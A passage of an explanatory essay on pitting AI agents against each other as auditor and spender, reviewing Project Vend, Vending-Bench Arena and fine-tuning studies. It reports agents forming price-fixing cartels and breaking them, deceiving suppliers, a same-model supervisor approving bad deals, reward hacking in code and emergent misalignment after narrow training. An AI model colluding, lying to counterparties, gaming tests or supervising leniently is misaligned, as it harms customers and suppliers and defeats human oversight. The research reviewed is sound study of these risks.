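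Anthropic says that Cash shared many of Claudius's deficiencies and blind spots, which "makes sense, given that they're the same underlying model". When an employee asked to lock in a price for a large January purchase of onions, Claudius had no objection and Cash called the price lock "brilliant", until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. At other times the two agents chatted all night and ended up writing about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic also suspects that training the models to be helpful made them run the business like "a friend who just wants to be nice", which would affect a manager as much as a shopkeeper.

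The approval rate alone doesn't prove that Cash was too soft, because most of the requests may have been reasonable. Anthropic also doesn't describe a trial with a manager from another model, and it improved the shop's tools and upgraded its models in the same period. The refunds are stronger evidence, because the generosity continued in forms that Cash's rules on prices and margins didn't cover. The auditor who insists on receipts but approves the split purchase fails in the same way.

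Cash and Claudius were also both supposed to make the shop succeed, so their goals were never opposed, and Cash gained nothing from finding a mistake. Project Vend therefore shows that a manager built on the same model can be a weak supervisor, but not whether a manager that gained from refusing would have refused more often.

Another new agent, Clothius, did better. It used its own tools to design and order T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear separation of roles, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. One model can evidently do two jobs when the work is different. But Clothius didn't have to approve or refuse anything Claudius did, so its success is evidence for dividing up tasks and little evidence about whether one agent can check another.

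Anthropic also got good results from procedures. When it made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, the quotes became more realistic. More forceful prompts eventually stopped the all-night chats and some of the unwise discounts. An administrator can fix many known faults this way without rivalry, but an auditor's job is to find the faults that nobody has noticed yet.

### Agents with competing goals

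Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which the agents' goals do conflict. Several agents run vending machines at the same location and compete for the same customers. According to *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), each agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, and is scored on its own profit over a simulated year. The agents can email one another, but each message reaches only the recipient it names and there is no shared channel, so an agent that wants to form a cartel has to organise it through individual emails. The study covers 2,583 emails from 20 runs involving 13 models.

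The agents fought but also made deals. In games between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in July 2026, all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol suggested that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). Vending Times (2026) reported that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in these games, Sol two and Kimi one. In one case, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, Opus 5 dropped a deal with Kimi and didn't mention it for a week, while both of Kimi's competitors undercut its prices.

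Making a deal and breaking it can serve the same goal. Suppose three sellers share the market equally at $2.15 and every customer buys the cheapest drink. Each seller makes 65 cents on a third of the sales, or about 22 cents per drink sold in the whole market. A seller that drops to $2.14 takes the whole market and makes 64 cents on every drink until the others respond. Suppose they respond with a permanent price war that leaves no one a profit, and let δ be the value today of a dollar earned in the next period. Keeping the deal is worth 0.217/(1 − δ) per drink and breaking it is worth 0.64, so it pays to keep the deal if δ is above about 0.66. An agent patient enough to meet that threshold will collude, while a less patient one with the same prompt will cheat.

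How often agents collude also depends on the model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), whose tests included Arena games against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices and divided up markets, though less often than earlier models. After one deal it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and it often threatened a price war against sellers who stopped cooperating. In the five games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 covered in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did. Five games is a small sample, but Fable 5 also formed cartels more often in Andon's other business simulations, in 9 of 12 runs compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

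Two later models differed even more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four Arena games without colluding. The task was still to make as much money as possible, so the difference probably came from the models' dispositions. An office could therefore lose or gain rivalry when its supplier replaces one model version with the next, even if nobody edits a prompt.

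Press reports have muddled the scores from these tests. Vending Times gives $11,182 as Opus 5's average balance in the games against Sol and Kimi, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) also describes it as the result of competition. On the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, it is what Opus 5 averaged when it ran a machine alone. For the September models, Andon Labs gives both figures:

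| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All three earned between 12% and 27% less with rivals nearby. Competition presumably explains some of this, although three machines at one location might each earn less even if their operators were not rivals.

The Arena agents were much harder on one another than Cash was on Claudius, perhaps because their goals let each gain at the others' expense. But they were also mostly newer models. Andon Labs notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models used in Project Vend, tended to turn down collusion on ethical grounds, so Cash's model may partly explain why it was mild. The Arena agents also often recognized that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation"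 and later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". An agent handling real public money might not be as ruthless or as willing to make deals.

### Copies of one model

Different models competed in all these Arena games from Andon's posts, so the games don't show how rival copies of one model would behave. The closest case is the match that included both Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7, two versions from one developer.

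*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tests matched agents in a simpler game, where two sellers repeatedly set prices. When both agents were GPT-5-mini and both gave future profits a lot of weight, they kept prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. The study found that differences between the agents generally weakened this tacit collusion, but a difference in model size alone did not. When a model with 14 billion weights played one with 32 billion, the larger one led on price and the smaller one followed. In at least one version of the game, an explicit instruction against colluding eliminated the price increase.

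An administrator may not get rivalry by giving two copies opposing scores. Sellers are as opposed as most prompts could make them, since a customer who buys from one doesn't buy from the other, yet two copies in that role still found a common interest. A spender and an auditor also share an interest if both want cases closed quickly.

A direct instruction against the bargain seems worth including, since it takes little effort to add and appears to have worked in the pricing game. The calculation about patience also suggests rotating the auditors. If an auditing agent handles one batch and never deals with the same spender again, a promise of easier paperwork next month has no value to it. Human audit offices rotate staff for similar reasons. Rotation may be less effective here, because the replacement is another copy of the same model and could accept the same kind of offer even with no history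 with the spender. The administrator would also need to keep notes of past deals out of the replacement's files.

### What providers let a role prompt change

An agency that rents a model can assign roles only within the limits its developer sets. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a document describing the character and conduct it wants Claude to have. The January 2026 version lets operators, the organisations that deploy Claude, give it a different name and personality, restrict it to certain tasks and tell it to withhold some information. Operators may not use a persona to make Claude abandon its principles. Claude may argue an assigned side, because the constitution's honesty rules apply only to sincere statements. Under the constitution, Claude should also show no special leniency when it monitors other models, including copies of itself.

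OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026. Its foundation is faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI. Instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what people want, so a model should normally follow a prompt that tells it to be a demanding auditor. Where the prompt gives no guidance, the auditor and the spending agent must both judge what would serve the people they work for, and the same values guide them both.

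These limits restrict the spender's role more than the auditor's. Neither document prohibits an agent from demanding receipts, holding up payments or reporting a colleague. But the spender in Madison's scheme also has a motive to hide its mistakes. Giving an agent that motive by prompt would conflict with the honesty both companies want from their models, and a government wouldn't want to do it anyway. It could instead tell the spender to favour speed and reliable suppliers, and the auditor to favour exposing faults. The two would then disagree about which payments should wait, but if asked directly about the split purchase, both should give the same honest answer.

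In practice, a goal can push a model past these limits. Andon Labs found that all three of its September models deceived suppliers, even though none of them colluded. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 79% of the prices it had really been paying. It had been told to make money, and it worked out for itself that lying would help. A demanding target could likewise give a spending agent a reason to hide things, even if nobody put that reason in its prompt.

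## Fine-tuning a separate copy for each office

If the base model's weights are open, or its developer trains private versions for customers, an agency can train one copy to audit and another to spend instead of relying on role prompts. Training can give the auditor habits that persist in situations the prompt doesn't cover, where prompted agents tended to fall back on the default persona. But those habits often also appear in work unrelated to auditing.

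### Making an auditor from examples

Staff begin by collecting cases, perhaps several hundred past payments, some with known faults and some without. For each case they write the answer they want from the auditor. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. A common alternative, direct preference optimization, uses two answers to each case and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. For the split purchase, the better answer might be to ask why the office paid one supplier $9,500 on two consecutive days, and the worse one to approve both payments because the documents match. The set also needs plenty of faultless payments, because otherwise a model that objects to everything would fit the examples perfectly.

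The agency can change all the weights, which means storing and running a whole second model, or it can train an adapter. With adapters, both offices can run on the same machines, and the software loads the auditor's adapter only for the auditor's work. Somebody has to check that it does, because if a technician forgets the adapter, the default persona will do the audit, and its reports may look normal enough that nobody notices for a while.

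Writing thousands of answers by hand is slow, so another model often writes most of them. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a complete procedure of this kind. They used it to give three small open models 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a saboteur that hides harm in helpful-looking advice. They defined each character in a constitution, here a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. An auditor's constitution might include "I would rather delay a payment than let a fault stay hidden." A larger model reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character, while the small model answers the same prompts without the constitution. Preference training then shifts the small model towards the larger model's answers and away from its own.

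In a second stage, the small model writes 10,000 reflections on its character, such as a long encyclopedia-style biography of itself, and 2,000 conversations in which it plays both speakers. Training on these texts is meant to teach it details missing from the constitution.

### Whether a trained character holds

Maiya and colleagues tried to break the characters by giving each model 500 ordinary prompts with added instructions, such as telling it to ignore any role-play and answer as its real self. They trained a separate program to tell the 11 characters apart and used it to predict which one had written each reply. Characters that existed only in a prompt often gave way to a generic helpful assistant. Characters created by steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs, held up well in two of the models and poorly in the third. Fine-tuned characters held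 up best on average.

Another test is closer to office work. The original model, with no special character, wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model had to continue when the user asked to hear more. On a scale where 1 means the program identified every character correctly, the fully trained models scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. Models that had only the preference training scored 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84, because they more often carried on as the assistant that had started the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin's experiment suggested that a model takes its current character partly from its own earlier turns, so a prompted auditor that takes over a file from the default persona may keep acting like that persona. A well-trained auditor seems more likely to return to its own character.

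Training also changed which traits the models chose. Maiya and colleagues told each model to adopt one of two traits without revealing which, and had another model work out the choice from its replies. Across about 150 traits, the trained models chose the desired traits more often and opposing traits less often, though the constitutions described only the desired ones. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of the traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after all three had learned the loving character. If training can make three different models this similar, it can probably make two copies of one model quite different.

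Most of these differences are in manner, though. The sarcastic, casual, protective and poetic versions of the Llama model all refused to say where to buy steroids. The program that detects sarcasm would also detect it in an auditor that sarcastically approved the split purchase. Training can change substance too. The saboteur's constitution called for misleading advice, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 67.4% to 53.9% in Llama. An auditor's examples therefore have to differ from the default persona's answers in what they approve and refuse, because examples that differ only in sternness will produce a stern assistant. All three models had fewer than 10 billion weights, so the results may not apply to the much larger models a government would buy.

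### How a narrow lesson spreads

Persona generalization happens when a trait trained in one domain spreads to domains absent from the training data. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Tan and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name. They fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, praising dictators and recommending crimes. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards to showcase interesting behaviour, but 6% were misaligned on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often emergent misalignment happens.

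Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests to say the code was for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, as the persona selection model would predict.

Training on other kinds of bad answers has similar effects. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance and then asked it for quick ways to make money. Its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Training on wrong answers in any one of many subjects produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. The researchers also found a pattern in the model's internal activity that was strongest when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned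 models behave better.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a pattern before any harmful training. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from how the prompt described the speaker. These differences lay along a few directions, which together form a subspace, and four unrelated topics shared much of that subspace.

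Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while blocking this subspace throughout. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to 0.0%. Blocking a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. When he added the subspace to the activity of the original model, which had received no harmful training, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. So the fine-tuning seems to draw on an idea of a reckless character that the model already has.

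However, blocking the subspace also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf warns that this score partly reuses the measure of misalignment, so some of the fall is automatic. But giving reckless advice on one subject may be part of being reckless in general. If so, nobody could remove the general recklessness and keep the reckless advice. Similarly, an auditor model might be unable to learn to suspect invoices without becoming more suspicious overall.

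### How common the effect is

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. They also disagree about how often this happens. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 open models on insecure code, only two showed it in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion weights. Models that started out better behaved also deteriorated more. Neither finding is reassuring for a government, which would probably want a large, well-behaved model.

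In Nadaf's 14-billion-weight model, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. Presenting the same code as teaching material didn't help, as the rate was then 4.5% to 8.0%. He did find the expected difference in the first adjustment that training made to the weights, but it was small. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and that apparently instant recoveries from it were largely due to differences in answer length. An agency therefore can't assume that its own training set will behave like a published one, even on the same subject.

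Stopping fine-tuning early may limit misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model throughout training and found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the last safe copy had learned an average of 93% of the task, though in one run it had learned only 75%. With GPT-4o, where they couldn't save copies during training, training in much smaller steps removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98% of the task.

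### Predicting the spread

Whether an agency can fully teach a model a trait in one subject and still confine it there depends on how the trait's frequency in that subject relates to its frequency in others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues measured this in five models with 7 to 14 billion weights in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026). They trained some models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and others to flatter users who asked legal or medical questions. They then measured how often each trait appeared in the subject the model had trained on (its in-domain rate) and in other subjects (its out-of-domain rate).

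The two rates fall close to a straight line once each has gone through a function called the probit. The probit turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, namely the point with that share of the curve to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1, and about 16% becomes −1. The relationship is then

probit(out-of-domain rate) ≈ α + β × probit(in-domain rate),

where α sets how often the trait appears elsewhere when its in-domain rate is 50%, and β sets how steeply this rises as the model learns the trait more thoroughly.

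For example, an auditor trained to suspect invoices might have α = −0.3 and β = 0.6. If it suspects half of them, the probit of its in-domain rate is 0, the predicted probit for another subject is −0.3, and the predicted rate of suspicion there is about 38%. If it suspects 80% of invoices, the two probits are about 0.84 and 0.2, and the predicted rate is about 58%. To keep the rate elsewhere at 20%, the agency would have to accept an auditor that suspected fewer than one invoice in five.

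For each pair of subjects, the models fell along roughly the same line, whatever their family or size. Mukherjee and colleagues could therefore estimate the line from some models and use it to predict results for another. This worked very well for flattery and moderately well for unsafe advice. One model's unsafe-advice line was much flatter than the others', at least between extreme sports and medicine.

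Most of the usual ways of restraining training, such as shorter training, smaller steps and penalties on large weights, reduced the spread mainly by reducing what the model learned. With adapters, each gain in learning brought about as much additional spread as with full fine-tuning. An adapter for the auditor does protect the spending office, whose agent never loads it, but the trait can still spread through the auditor's conduct about as far as if the agency had retrained the whole model.

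Changing which layers were trained made a bigger difference. A language model processes text through a sequence of layers. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three, unsafe advice spread less at the same level of learning than when they trained only the first three. Between medicine and do-it-yourself advice, for example, the slope was 0.37 for the last layers and 0.63 for the first. Training the later layers gave the lower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons within individual models. The table continues the illustrative example with a flatter line and the same α.

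| In-domain rate | Predicted rate elsewhere, β = 0.6 | Predicted rate elsewhere, β = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 28% |
| 50% | 38% | 38% |
| 80% | 58% | 50% |
| 95% | 75% | 61% |

In this example the flatter line helps only when the auditor has learned the trait well, and even then suspicion still spreads a lot.

Whichever layers they trained, flattery appeared outside the trained subject about as often as inside it. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the model treats every subject as if it were the one it trained on. Nobody has measured whether an auditor's suspicion also spreads beyond the trained subject. Suspicion may resemble flattery more than unsafe advice because, like flattery, it is an attitude towards the person making the request and isn't tied to a subject. If this guess is right, choosing which layers to train probably wouldn't confine suspicion to one subject.

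The straight line seems to conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein's claim that stopping early keeps most of the skill and avoids the harm. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report results that fit the line better. When they varied the learning schedule, they found no strong run that matched the others on its narrow task while staying better aligned overall. Yet both findings could be right if the trained subject is far from the subjects tested. With α = −3 and β = 1, an in-domain rate of 93% predicts only 6% elsewhere, but 99.9% predicts 54%. Misalignment would then seem to appear suddenly at the end of training, even though the model had followed the same line throughout. Insecure code is further from everyday conversation than medical advice is, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

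### Spread from ordinary office material

Emergent misalignment is a concern even for an agency that would never train an auditor on sabotage, because data it might actually choose can also shift a model's views on other subjects. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, factually defensible answers that leaned right, and another on the same questions with answers that leaned left. The answers named no parties or politicians, and all the sets passed OpenAI's screening. Each model then shifted in the direction of its training on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was 0.186 to the right for one and 0.168 to the left for the other. Some answers were much more extreme. When asked about Black people, the right-leaning model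 attributed remaining disparities mainly to differences in skills and preferences rather than discrimination. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the left-leaning model argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it.

Practical material had nearly as large an effect. Sixty-two questions about business and finance, such as pricing and revenue forecasts, produced roughly three quarters of the shift, and 50 pieces of workplace advice on hiring and reviews produced about 90% of the left-leaning shift. Even answers that Graham and colleagues wrote to be balanced moved the model somewhat to the right. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), training a model to support certain sports teams also changed its political answers, with no clear reason for the particular changes.

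An audit office's examples will contain views about thrift, regulation and which excuses are acceptable. An auditor trained on them might examine a welfare programme more harshly than a road-building programme with the same paperwork, or the reverse. The agency would then have two agents that disagree partly about politics, when it wanted them to disagree about whether to reveal faults.

Graham and colleagues compared training with a prompt that contained five of the training examples. The prompt produced most of the same shift on new economics questions but much less on other subjects. An agency that mainly wants a certain style of audit could therefore try a few worked cases in the prompt before it trains anything. This would give a quick but incomplete preview of where training might lead, because training sometimes produced large shifts where the prompt had produced none. Mixing the economics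 examples with an equal amount of general material helped limit the shifts, though unevenly. The right-leaning model kept a clear shift in only 2 of 10 subjects, but the left-leaning one kept about half its average shift and still leaned left in all 10.

Reading the training examples or the office's charter is unlikely to reveal which other values fine-tuning will change. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on single values from Anthropic's constitution and recorded how this changed their choices when two values conflicted. Similarity between the descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of only 0.05. Similarity in the models' internal activity as they applied each value was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45, but it still left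 most of the pattern unexplained. An agency could use this second comparison to rule out some unwanted changes, but it would still have to test the trained auditor on questions far from auditing.

### Training good traits

Good traits can spread as well. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. This training made up only 5% of a larger run. In one version, it used only conversations about health. That version did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health than a model given the same amount of ordinary training. On programming tasks that no honest program could pass, for example, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

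The conversations alone didn't produce the improvement. In a further experiment covering several subjects, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, and found no significant improvement on any of ten tests. The trained models refused more often, though in everyday conversation refusals rose only from 1.5% to 2.7%.

A model trained on good traits across many subjects was also harder to make behave badly. When a prompt told the comparison model to act as a bad medical adviser, its average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful medical advice improved both models by about the same amount, so the training had made the model resist bad roles but not roles in general. Later training on harmful medical advice also damaged its broader conduct less, but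 this comparison was with a model that had not yet had any of this reinforcement learning, so a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

This is encouraging for an audit office. The agency could reward an agent for exposing faults in invoices and hope that it also becomes more candid about grants, contracts and its own mistakes. But this kind of training doesn't create a rival, because a spender with the same training would also become more candid. If a developer builds such traits into the base model, both offices start with them. The resistance to bad roles would then restrict the spender more than the auditor, as the providers' own rules do.

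### Losing the other characters

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's ability to play any role consistently. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had four large models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people, asking every question ten times. They tested three versions of each model: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned on secure code. The original GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme answers 19% of the time, while the version trained on insecure code did so 73% of the time. Training on insecure code also made each character's repeated answers less consistent, by an average of 75% on Costa and Vicente's measure.

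The harmless training also did damage. Models trained on secure code lost 60% of their consistency, and GPT-4o's share of extreme answers rose to 48%. Most of the disagreements were a single point on a six-point scale, whereas models trained on insecure code more often gave substantially different answers. One of the four models still lost 26% of its consistency when trained on correct medical advice with a gentler recipe, as did a smaller, related model. A general knowledge test showed no clear loss, so an agency that checked only its auditor's general ability would miss the damage.

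An auditor that rates how suspicious each payment looks might therefore give the same invoice different ratings on different days, even if its training examples were all sound. It may also need to play other characters, because auditors find hidden faults partly by imagining how a dishonest official would hide them. Nadaf found that when he prevented training from changing weights tied to the reckless persona, the model became much worse at portraying a capable wrongdoer on request. Making an auditor safer in this way could make it worse at imagining what a dishonest official would do.

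### What to teach each office

Giving each office its own copy solves part of the problem. A trait trained into the auditor can't spread to the spender, because the auditor's training doesn't change the spender's weights. If both offices shared one set of trained weights, a trait trained under one role prompt could appear under the other. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a penalty that reduces this spread by keeping the model close to its original behaviour under a different prompt.

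If the auditor's suspicion spreads beyond invoices, the auditor could distrust its own supervisors' instructions or treat an employee who reports a fraud as a suspect. But if its training didn't spread at all, it would be no use for the split purchase unless the examples included split purchases. The first criterion for a rival interest was that it appears in cases nobody foresaw, which requires it to generalize. So the agency needs the trait to extend to unfamiliar kinds of fault but not to unrelated work. In the terms of Mukherjee and colleagues, the agency wants a steep line to the first and a flat line to the second, and there is no known way to set the two separately.

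The agency has more influence over which trait it teaches. Betley and colleagues' security-course experiment and OpenAI's experiment with correct answers both suggest that the character implied by the examples matters more than the subject. An auditor who rejects a payment, explains the specific reason and withdraws the objection once the missing receipt turns up comes across as a careful professional, while one who rejects it because suppliers always lie comes across as someone who thinks badly of people. Models trained on either kind of example might do equally well on the training cases, but we expect them to behave very differently on other cases. Errors in the examples could matter for the same reason. If past auditors accused honest suppliers and the agency copies those reports into its training set, it will be training the model on wrong answers, which caused the problems in OpenAI's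 experiments.

The spender is harder to train. Madison's spending official has reasons to hide mistakes, and an agency could train these into an agent with examples in which it splits purchases and gives evasive replies. Those examples would closely resemble code with undisclosed security holes. To give the auditor something to catch, the agency would risk making the agent dishonest about everything, including things the auditor never sees. It would be safer to leave the spender untrained, or to train it on honest examples of pursuing speed and reliable suppliers, a goal that a prompt could have given it. But as with the prompts, the two offices would then clash over delays and not over whether to reveal a fault.

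## Training both offices in one set of weights

An agency can also train a single model to do both jobs. Each training example begins with a role prompt, either the auditor's or the spender's, and all the examples adjust the same weights. After training, the prompt alone determines which role the model takes. The agency has one model to store, test and update instead of two, and training for either role can teach the model what both need to know, such as the procurement rules.

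Training the model for one office may also change how it behaves in the other. The auditor's examples teach the model how to reply under the auditor's prompt, but they don't prevent its replies under the spender's prompt from changing. A model that learns to suspect invoices as the auditor may start to delay its own payments as the spender. It would be worse if training the spender to trust suppliers made the auditor trust them too, which could also happen. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how traits spread between subjects, but a trait can also spread between prompts on the same subject.

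### OpenAI's goblins

ChatGPT used to let users choose from several personalities. The prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", described a playful mentor with a taste for the strange. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how training for this personality led several models to mention goblins habitually.

OpenAI first noticed the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and when staff checked its verbal tics, they found that "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT than before the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more often. GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures even more often, and this time OpenAI traced most of the goblins to the Nerdy personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

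The cause was the reward OpenAI used to train the Nerdy personality. It scored how well replies fitted the personality, and it happened to favour metaphors with creatures in them. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher than other replies to the same problem. OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet as training went on, mentions of these creatures without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it.

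OpenAI thinks that later training amplified the habit. Developers often reuse a model's own replies as examples for fine-tuning, so some of the replies rewarded for mentioning goblins became examples, and the next round of training made goblins more common. Staff found many goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to the prompt in Codex, its coding app. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures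 unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

This was a verbal habit rather than a value. A model that mentions goblins doesn't favour different outcomes, so we can't tell from this case whether a preference for exposing faults would spread as easily. OpenAI also wasn't rewarding the opposite behaviour under its other prompts. An agency that trained both offices would be doing so when it trained the spender, which might counteract some of what spread from the auditor. The agency can more easily prevent the recycling of replies, by keeping the auditor's reports out of the spender's training examples.

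### A default persona underneath the roles

Some trained behaviours spread beyond the prompt they were trained under, and others hardly do. To explain this, Zhao, Wu and colleagues suggested in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (October 2026) that a model's default persona still influences its replies when a prompt assigns a role, and that each prompt adds a local persona of its own. Training that changes the default persona would then affect replies under every prompt, while training that changes only a local persona would affect replies only under that persona's prompt.

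A small experiment with the open model Qwen3-4B motivated the idea. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy, with no role prompt, to accept harmful requests. They then tested both the original and the copy under two different prompts, one to refuse such requests and one to accept them.

| Model | Prompt | Harmful requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.0% |
| Original | Refuse harmful requests | 0.0% |
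| Original | Accept everything | 76.1% |
| Trained to accept | None | 100.0% |
| Trained to accept | Refuse harmful requests | 26.2% |
| Trained to accept | Accept everything | 100.0% |

The instructions reduced each model's default behaviour but did not eliminate it. The instruction to refuse removed about three quarters of the trained behaviour, and the original model still refused about a quarter of the requests when told to accept them. If a shared model has learned to approve payments readily, a strict auditor's prompt will probably make it much stricter but leave some of the leniency.

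### Measuring narrowness

Zhao and colleagues needed a measure of how closely a behaviour stays tied to its training prompt. They define narrowness as

narrowness = (rate under the training prompt) − (average rate under the other prompts),

leaving out any prompt that explicitly asks for the behaviour. Suppose the model questions 80% of doubtful invoices under the auditor's prompt. If it also questions 70% under other prompts, the narrowness is 10 points, and the auditor's suspicion has spread almost everywhere. If it questions 5% under other prompts, the narrowness is 75 points. A model that has learned nothing also scores close to zero, so narrowness means little without the rate under the training prompt.

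OpenAI compared proportions and Zhao and colleagues use differences, so the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. If goblins rise from 1% to 10% of Nerdy replies and from 0.1% to 1% of other replies, both rates have grown tenfold, but narrowness has risen from 0.9 to 9 percentage points. An agency should look at the rate in the other office as well as either measure.

For their main test, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 copies of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, one for each combination of model, behaviour and prompt. The four behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem, a form of reward hacking. The 15 prompts ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" to roles such as a secretary, a merchant and a homunculus born of alchemy.

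Before this training, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default persona. They gave the model 10,000 passages of web text under each prompt, recorded its internal activity at the last point before a reply would begin, and averaged the recordings. A prompt's distance is the angle-based difference between its average and the average with no role prompt.

Behaviours trained under more distant prompts tended to be narrower. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. An agency with access to the weights could therefore rank draft prompts by distance before training, but only roughly, because the correlation varied between behaviours, and Zhao and colleagues warn against using distance to estimate how far a particular behaviour will spread.

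They also tested which parts of the text a trained model's behaviour depends on. They used activation patching, which runs the trained model but replaces its internal activity at one layer, and at certain positions in the text, with the untrained model's activity on the same input. If the behaviour becomes less common, those positions were helping to produce it. Patching the role prompt had more effect on narrow behaviours, while patching the short header that opens the assistant's turn had more effect on broad ones. In one model, patching the header cut reward hacking from 72% to 46%. The header is the same whichever office the model is working for, so a behaviour that depends on it can easily appear in both.

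The goblin habit was much better confined in this study than OpenAI's experience would suggest. One of the 15 prompts was nearly identical to the first line of the Nerdy prompt, and the habit had a narrowness of about 62 points when trained under it. But Zhao and colleagues taught the habit from examples in one short run, while OpenAI used rewards on a much larger model that went through many other rounds of training.

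### Training history

Those other rounds may matter a lot. Zhao and colleagues trained some models in two stages, first with no role prompt and then with one, and found that the first stage made the effects of the second spread. The table gives average results for goblins over three role prompts.

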